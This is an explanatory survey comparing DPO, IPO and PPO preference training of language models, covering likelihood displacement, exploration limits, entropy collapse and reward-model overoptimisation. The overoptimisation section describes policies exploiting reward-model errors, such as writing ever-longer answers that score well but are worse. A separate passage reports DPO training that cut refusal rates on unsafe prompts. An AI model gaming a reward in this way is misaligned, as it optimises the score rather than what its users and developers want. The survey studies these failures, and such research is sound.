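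Xu and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic problem with eight prompts, eight possible responses and preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. They attribute this to the KL penalty. PPO also performed better than DPO in their comparison on real benchmarks.

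### Can DPO leave the reference policy's support?

Some papers say that DPO can never leave the reference policy's support, which is the set of responses to which that policy gives a probability above zero. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls it "mathematically impossible" to learn responses that the reference policy would never generate, because the KL divergence would be infinite. It also says that the gradient vanishes for a preferred response with a reference probability close to zero, because the response's implicit reward becomes infinite.

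The first claim is true of the closed-form optimum π*, which multiplies each reference probability by a finite number. It isn't true of every minimiser of the DPO loss. The policy that writes y3 90% of the time is a counterexample. Its KL divergence is infinite, but DPO never calculates it.

The claim about the gradient doesn't account for the starting weight, which is 0.5 for every pair, even if the preferred response has a one-in-a-billion probability. If the rejected response's probability stays fixed, the weight shrinks only as the preferred response becomes more likely. With β at 0.1, the weight would still be 0.17 when the preferred response had become ten million times as likely and reached 1%. A very unlikely response in the dataset can therefore still produce a substantial update.

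### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of even the preferred response, while that of the rejected response falls further. Pal and colleagues described this in 2024, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement. It also occurs in models that process images. In the experiments in *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps.

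The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap. In the 99% policy above, B has dropped from 9% to 0.4% and the loss is still minimal. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point geometrically. The solutions for a pair form a line, and both probabilities are zero at one end. But this doesn't explain why training would move in that direction. If every response had its own weight, a training step on A and B would always make B more likely. B's fall must come from what responses share, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms.

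One explanation is that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before they run DPO, so those responses resemble its typical output. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that the average of log(π / π_ref) over the reference policy's own responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy. Typical responses must therefore become less likely on average. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of preferred summaries fell when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning but stayed above zero when it did not. This explanation is incomplete, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

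They attribute the drop in the preferred response's probability to its similarity to the rejected response. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out most other possible causes. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply.

A simplified case shows how DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose the network represents each answer by a single number for how negative it is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it towards less negative answers, and "Yes" is the least negative. If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, a small step makes both "No" and "Never" less likely and "Yes" more likely. Real models represent tokens with thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues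 proved that the overlap between a token's numbers and the direction of the update still determines which tokens gain.

For longer responses, they measured how similar the two responses in a pair were with a score based on the model's internal representations of them. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each set with a different level of similarity. The probability of the preferred responses fell more when the pairs were more similar, and it rose with the least similar pairs. The number of differences in wording did not predict displacement in these tests, although Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with few such differences caused it.

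A third mechanism, the "squeezing effect", occurs when training lowers the probability of a response that was already unlikely. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a gradient step that lowers the third, with a step size of 1, changes them to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The most likely token gains probability, while the middle one loses more than half of its own, although the update did not target it. A preferred response that contains the middle token therefore becomes less likely too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain some of the odd behaviour of off-policy DPO. PPO also lowers the probability of bad responses, but those responses come from the policy's own samples, which seldom include very unlikely tokens.

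A fall in a response's total probability can overstate how much the model has changed. Because token probabilities multiply, one token that becomes a hundred times less likely makes the whole response a hundred times less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few such outlier tokens.

### Where the probability goes, and when it does harm

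Any probability that the preferred and rejected responses lose goes to other responses. This displacement is harmless if the other responses are as good as the preferred one. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the responses that gained the most were the same word in lower case or with a space in front.

DPO may even improve a model while making preferred responses somewhat less likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As preferred summaries became less likely, the models' win rates first rose, then fell. In a separate toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO moved substantial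 probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Fisch and colleagues worked out that, in a very simple language model that ignores word order, DPO shifts probability towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. If B's main difference from A were the word "cycling", the model would drift towards "cycling cycling cycling". A real language model has much more structure to prevent this, but the example shows that a response can score well on the comparison without resembling anything a labeller liked.

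The clearest harm so far is a drop in refusals of unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in an unsafe set, then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, with refusals preferred to compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and the preferred one was usually picked by a reward model. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model had learned to avoid one kind of refusal, and much of the probability moved to harmful answers.

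These pairs came from the models themselves, so off-policy data can't have caused the displacement. A dataset of human-labeled responses from various other models caused none. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs whose responses were least similar also solved the problem and raised refusal rates. PPO differs here because it samples repeatedly. If its policy began to comply with unsafe requests, the next rollouts would include those answers, and a competent reward model would give them low scores, whereas DPO would continue to train on the original two refusals.

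Mathematics is also a concern, because a problem usually has few correct answers, so any probability that a correct answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on maths and reasoning.

Several variants of DPO are designed to keep the probability of preferred responses from falling. Some add a supervised term that directly raises it. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, though refusal rates rose less than with filtered pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) lets developers choose whether the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses should each rise or fall, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective. These changes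 can keep B's probability from falling in the beach example, but they provide no evidence about whether C is better.

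## How far beyond the initial data can sampling take a model?

PPO can train a policy to produce summary C, which is better than A and B, even if C was never in the preference data. For that to happen, the policy has to sample C during training, and the reward model has to score it correctly. Both become less likely the further C is from the initial data.

### Waiting for a rare response

PPO finds new responses only by sampling from the policy, so it relies on chance to turn up something better. A response with probability p takes about 1/p rollouts to appear, on average. That many rollouts have a 63% chance of including the response, and a 95% chance requires about three times as many.

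*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) calls this passive exploration. Deliberate exploration instead steers sampling toward unusual responses whose labels would be informative, for example by adding a bonus to the DPO loss. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) classifies both PPO and online DPO as passive.

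Sampling can find a rare, very good response much sooner if the reward improves gradually along the way. Suppose the response depends on three unusual choices, each of which the policy makes independently 1% of the time, so that all three occur together once in a million samples. If the reward rises only when all three are present, the policy needs about a million samples to find the response. If each choice raises the reward a little, the policy can find the first within about a hundred samples and make it common, then do the same for the second and third, which takes only a few hundred samples in total.

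### Lower bounds on the number of samples

The KL weight β determines how rare a response can be at the start and still dominate the best policy. That policy weights each response's initial probability by exp(r/β), so a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by 485 million when β is 0.05. At the smaller β, a response that starts at one in 100 million and scores one point more than everything else would make up 83% of the best policy's output, but finding it would take about 100 million samples from the reference policy. A small β therefore allows very large improvements that sampling is unlikely to find.

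Xie and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for online DPO, using a problem with only two possible responses. They proved that for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy from which online DPO can fail for at least

½ × exp(1 / (8β))

rounds, with one labelled pair per round. Failure means that every policy so far is at least 0.125 below the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective, and its probability does not shrink as β does. The formula gives about 260 rounds for a β of 0.02 and about 134,000 for a β of 0.01. The reason is simple: the reference policy almost never chooses the better response, so training may never see it.

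The same bound applies to offline DPO, so it isn't a reason to choose PPO over DPO. Xie and colleagues note that PPO, despite its on-policy sampling, also fails when the reference policy rarely produces good responses.

Foster and colleagues state the limit in terms of coverage. Their coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, where π* is the best policy. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the reference policy before a high-reward one turns up by chance. They show that the number of samples must be at least on the order of

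min( C_cov , exp(R_max / β) )

where R_max is the largest possible reward. For online DPO, this is also a bound on the number of labels. Deliberate exploration can get by with far fewer labels, because it doesn't waste them on responses it already understands. But Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that can only query the language model by sampling from it still has to generate about this many responses in the worst case. Clever exploration saves labelling, which is often the more expensive part, but a poor starting model still makes the search long.

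These worst-case results concern the wait for the first useful sample, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* points out that they do not show how quickly a method learns after that. It shows that if each batch is large enough to carry some information about the better responses, ordinary on-policy DPO improves its coverage from round to round without an exploration bonus. Developers usually start from a fine-tuned model that already writes some good responses, so the exponential bound matters mainly for behaviour that is very rare in that model.

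### How the search narrows during training

The KL penalty discourages making a very rare response common. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in ten multiplies it by 100 million, so the penalty subtracts 18.4 × β from the response's reward. That is 0.37 points at the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, and 1.84 points at a β of 0.1. The best policy under this penalty makes such a response that common only if it scores well above the alternatives.

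Falling entropy narrows the search further. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens the policy picks, and it is zero if the policy always picks the same one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse, in which entropy falls very low during training and the policy chooses from only a small set of tokens. The paper attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

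The cause is a feedback loop described in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a maths problem has two equally good solutions, which the policy writes 9% and 1% of the time. A batch of eight rollouts has a 53% chance of including the common solution and an 8% chance of including the rare one. Training therefore reinforces the common solution far more often, which makes it even more common. The rare solution can eventually disappear from the samples.

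Developers can try to counteract this by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

The KL penalty can also help, since it discourages the policy from abandoning responses that the reference policy writes often. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. Without it, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed, as small numerical differences between the rollout software and the training software grew out of control. In the main run, though, they removed the penalty after the first stage of training because they expected it to restrict exploration. The penalty can therefore support exploration or limit it, depending on how stable training is without it.

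### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, code and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer. None of the experiments below used a reward model trained on human preferences.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

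Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to about 51%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across several model families. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found only small differences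 between the six algorithms they compared, which included PPO and GRPO.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The pattern was similar for code, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

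Low entropy explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty protects exploration.

Yue and colleagues found one method that clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This training is off-policy, so responses from a stronger model can take a model further than its own samples do.

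The main reply is that a falling pass@k can hide real gains. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing training from 5 to 20 epochs raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

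They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updates on these problems can only lower the probability of the sampled wrong answers, which raises the probability of other answers.

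This is good evidence that training can extend a model's practical reach, but 256 failures don't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem before training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Longer training and larger models may also matter. The ProRL project reported in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. When Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model, its success over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that the model first discovers solutions and later learns to produce them consistently.

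How far sampling can take a model also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-training checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When the checkpoint first underwent supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, pass@32 rose substantially, then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had apparently already taught the model most of what it could otherwise have discovered. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result on synthetic problems that require either forward or backward reasoning. Models that had seen only one strategy during fine-tuning plateaued at about 50% to 60% accuracy on harder problems, while a model that had seen both learned to choose the right one.

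Later in 2026, two papers reached conclusions closer to the sceptics'. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including the second version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model if that model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and then subtracted the reverse cases. By this measure, newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often. A model may fail eight times on a problem it could solve with more attempts, so if anything this method should have overstated the number of new abilities. However,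 all of the starting models were already trained to reason at length, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 on 120 competition maths problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. To find the individual choices behind the gain, they let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning once the trained model had made a few decisions for it. Whether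 those decisions count as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, and Zhang and colleagues say the wider question is still under debate.

The evidence suggests that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes small open models more reliable on problems they can already solve some of the time. It can also produce some new successes, especially early in training, on problems the model always fails, or when the model has not yet learned from worked solutions. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

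It is also unclear how much of this applies to preference training. The feedback loop that makes common solutions more common should still operate, because it comes from the sampling. But there is no single correct summary of a text, for example, so pass@k has no direct equivalent. A learned reward model gives graded scores, which might guide the policy through intermediate steps that a right-or-wrong check would not reward. But it can also give a high score to a new response that isn't good.

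### Overoptimisation

As PPO moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model was trained on, the scores become less reliable. PPO also tends to move the policy towards the reward model's errors, because it reinforces an overrated response just as it does a good one. Eventually the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

Measuring how far sampling can take a model is expensive with human labelers, because every version of the policy would need many new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies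 with PPO against the proxies. They could compare the proxy's score with the gold score at any point in training.

The gold score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

R = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 points when the KL divergence is about 20. At a divergence of about 150, all of the improvement has gone. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula also fits DPO, with win rates in place of the gold score.

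Gao and colleagues separate two causes, one of which is ordinary noise. If a proxy score is the true reward plus random error, and the two have equal variance, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average only one point above average in true reward. The policy's true reward then rises half as fast as its proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true reward goes down.

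They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the preference pairs. The reward model may learn that length is good in general, and PPO will train the policy to write longer and longer answers, even after the extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

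Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. In this experiment, it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their method also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want, so it may understate the problem in real RLHF.

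They could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M , K ) )

The logarithm arises because the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, so each further improvement requires many times more draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%, even with no limit on how far the policy can move. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference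 policy brings no more true reward and risks overoptimisation.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing A with B gives no information about C. Under this assumption, a policy that produces responses outside the preference data gains nothing on average. This is too pessimistic for real reward models, which generalise to some extent. Even so, the formula fitted the experiments of Aouad and colleagues well. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, but optimised by picking or reweighting samples from a fixed policy rather than by running PPO.

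### Labelling the new policy's responses

The most direct remedy is to collect labels on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on them, so that it learns from the kind of response it has to score. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic, and in 2023 Meta gathered new human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using its latest models. More recent pipelines, such as Phi-4's, often replace the human labellers with a model. This makes each round cheaper but adds no new human judgement.

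Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model over k rounds. If the total distance d is split equally between rounds, and each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the starting one, the final true reward is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. With the constants from the example above and a total KL divergence of 100, the final true reward would be about 0.8 with a single round and about 6.3 with four. The assumptions are generous, because they imply that the policy has just as much room to improve in every round.

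Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round and the true reward improved, but for most versions of the procedure the gains shrank after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version.

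Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, which included using only the latest comparisons. The older pairs still contain information about responses that the policy might return to.

Wolf and colleagues also compared different starting points for the policy in each round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice, but it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy keeps that progress, but also keeps any flaws learned from the previous reward model, and policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The latest policy's entropy may also have fallen so low that its responses no longer vary much, which leaves even a much better reward model few differences to score.

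## How much does on-policy sampling help in experiments?

The simplest test of on-policy sampling is to train the same model with PPO and with DPO. Researchers who have done this disagree about which method is better, partly because PPO's results depend heavily on tuning. More careful experiments keep the loss function fixed and change only where the responses come from. In most of them, fresh samples produce a better policy from the same preference data, but the advantage varies widely between tasks.

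### Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO

The Stanford team that introduced DPO found that it matched or beat PPO. In their most controlled task, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. They also trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People comparing the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time.

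The film-review result probably reflects the difficulty of running PPO more than any advantage of fixed data. The two methods have the same objective, so PPO with the true reward should come close to the best possible policy if the optimisation works. The dialogue experiment used the best of 128 responses from a fine-tuned model as a stand-in for PPO, because the public PPO model tested did no better than the base model Pythia-2.8B.

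Early results in PPO's favour were no more conclusive, as Lambert pointed out at the end of 2023 in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*. The developers of the Starling model found that DPO brought no significant improvement, but their starting model had already gone through another form of offline preference training. Nvidia reported that PPO did slightly better, but used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times the rate that had worked for DPO elsewhere.

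Xu and colleagues therefore worked out how to make PPO perform well before they compared it with DPO. They improved it by rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, using much larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the current one so that the KL penalty constrained it less. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts after supervised fine-tuning. Untuned PPO reduced this to 18.0%, which on its own would have suggested that PPO damages the model, but tuned PPO raised it to 44.4%.

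On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, the tuned PPO model's responses won 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the DPO model's won 30%, and the rest were ties. Zeng and colleagues still cited this result in October 2026, when they concluded that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in post-training. The result comes from 7-billion-parameter models and a single judge, which is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

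The safety results of Xu and colleagues show more clearly where DPO struggles. They started with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions, then trained it on preference pairs about safe answers. PPO made 99.5% of its answers safe without further changes, but DPO managed only 55.4%. The starting model's answers looked little like those in the pairs. When they first fine-tuned it on the safe answers from the preference dataset, DPO reached 71.8%. Also removing every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised this to 95.8%, but made the model less helpful.

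The widest gap came on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, where PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. But the experiment differed from normal RLHF because PPO ran each new program against test cases and so received a true reward. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. PPO also didn't always improve on supervised fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 30.0% of the introductory APPS problems after supervised fine-tuning and 29.4% after PPO.

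Ivison and colleagues ran the most even-handed of these comparisons. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with PPO and with DPO on each of five preference datasets, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Each PPO run used a reward model trained on the same pairs as the DPO run. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, or 0.7 on average.

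PPO and DPO differed more on some individual skills than on that average. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often prefer toxic answers. On that dataset, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

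The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 different datasets, the models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Enlarging PPO's reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average by only 0.6 points, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a school-level maths benchmark, rose from 53% to 58%.

PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference pairs, which standard DPO cannot do. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. But adding maths and coding prompts to the training of a Llama 3 model lowered its average score from 65.8 to 58.9, which was below its score before preference training.

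| Comparison | Starting model | Task and measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO experiments | GPT-J, 6B | Reddit summaries, wins against human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.611 | 0.718 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | Share of answers judged safe | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama, 34B | CodeContests, problems solved | 0% | 22.4% |
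| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, 13B | UltraFeedback pairs, average benchmark score | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | UltraFeedback pairs, average benchmark score | 64.1 | 64.9 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sampling. PPO also has a separate reward model, a value network and a KL penalty applied to its own responses, all of which DPO lacks. Any of these could explain why PPO does better in a comparison. PPO could also do worse because its batch size was poorly chosen.

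### One loss, with and without fresh samples

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed most of these differences by using the same loss for both online and offline training. PPO was unsuitable because it needs samples from the current policy, so they chose a close relative of DPO called IPO. Its loss for each pair is

( log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

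Like DPO, IPO raises the log ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, but it aims for a fixed gap between them, which is 5 when β is 0.1. This target keeps the gap from growing without limit, as it can under DPO when each pair has only one label.

They used four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and conversations from Chat Arena. Following Gao and colleagues, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model on the original human labels, then used it to relabel every pair.

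In the offline version, a 770-million-parameter policy was trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online version, a proxy preference model of the same size was first trained on those pairs. At every step, the policy then generated two responses to each prompt in the batch, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy took an IPO step on the new pairs. Both versions therefore relied on the same gold labels.

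Tang and colleagues also used the gold model to evaluate the finished policies, comparing their responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a baseline policy trained online against the gold model. Because a policy's quality depends on how far it has moved from the supervised model, they compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from that model.

Both online and offline training showed overoptimisation, with win rates that rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At a given divergence, online training was generally better, and its highest win rate beat offline training's on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena. If anything, the tuning favoured offline training, which was tried with three learning rates, three values of β and runs of up to 20,000 steps, while online training used only one configuration.

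However, they did not try to equalise compute. Online training has to generate responses and run a second model, so the ranking could differ for a developer with a fixed budget.

### Replaying the online data out of order

Online training might outperform offline training only because the policy trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and used the pairs to train a new policy offline. If the new policy starts from the same weights and trains on the pairs in their original order, it should make the same updates as the online run. They confirmed that it did so almost exactly, then shuffled the pairs and trained again, so the policy received the same prompts, responses and labels in a different order.

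Shuffling the pairs from the online run removed most of the advantage. On three of the datasets, the policy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original pairs, so variety alone can't explain the gap. In the online run, the policy trains on each pair when it is likely to write those responses. After shuffling, it may see a pair from the end of the run in its first few steps, when it would almost never write either response, or a pair from the beginning after it has stopped writing anything similar.

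Shuffling the pairs lowered win rates only when it moved them far enough from their original positions. The samples can therefore be slightly out of date, which is why versions of DPO that refresh their samples every few steps can work well.

The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled data brought the offline policy much closer to the online one, so having the right responses seemed to matter more than seeing them in the right order. This still requires sampling, because the data comes from running the online training first.

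The loss function also matters. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler method that fine-tunes the policy on the better of two responses and ignores the worse. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most of the datasets, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as training online. Timing may therefore matter mainly for losses that lower a response's probability. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy almost never writes can have odd side effects, such as the squeezing effect, whereas learning to copy a good response is useful at any stage.

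### Why better responses made worse training data

Another possible explanation is that the responses in the original dataset weren't good enough. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. They labelled the pairs with the gold model and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy barely improved on the supervised model and remained far worse than the policy that generated its training data.

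IPO's theory predicts that the best solution to the offline problem should improve on the policy that generated the data, provided that policy gives every response some reasonable probability. In practice, however, a highly trained policy generates only a narrow range of responses. The pairs then show which of two excellent responses is slightly better, but never compare an excellent response with the mediocre ones that the policy being trained generates. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, the policy can learn to distinguish them without becoming more likely to generate either.

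Two other datasets paired responses from different stages of the online run. Pairing responses from step 800 with responses from step 4,000 gave a clearer contrast in quality but didn't help much. Pairing responses from the supervised model with responses from step 800 worked considerably better. The original dataset was also hard to beat. Its responses were close to what the supervised model would write anyway, because that model had trained on all of them.

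For offline training, then, having at least one response in the pair that the policy could plausibly have written seems to matter more than having two excellent responses. The safety results of Xu and colleagues fit this pattern, because DPO improved after they moved the model closer to the responses in the preference data.

### Policies that rank well but write badly

The implicit rewards of a policy trained with IPO or DPO can rank any two responses. Tang and colleagues used these rankings to test whether offline training does worse than online training because the policy ranks responses poorly.

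The proxy preference model ranked responses more accurately than the offline policy. It agreed with the gold model on 70% to 90% of its training pairs, depending on the dataset, while the offline policy peaked at around 70%. The proxy was also more accurate on pairs from the online run, though its accuracy fell as the run went on and the responses looked less like its training data. This decline helps to explain why online training eventually overoptimises, since fresh samples are useful only while the proxy can label them accurately.

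But making the policy better at ranking responses would probably not close the gap. On the original dataset, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly under half correctly, about chance, and still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. None of the policies could rank pairs of their own responses reliably better than chance.

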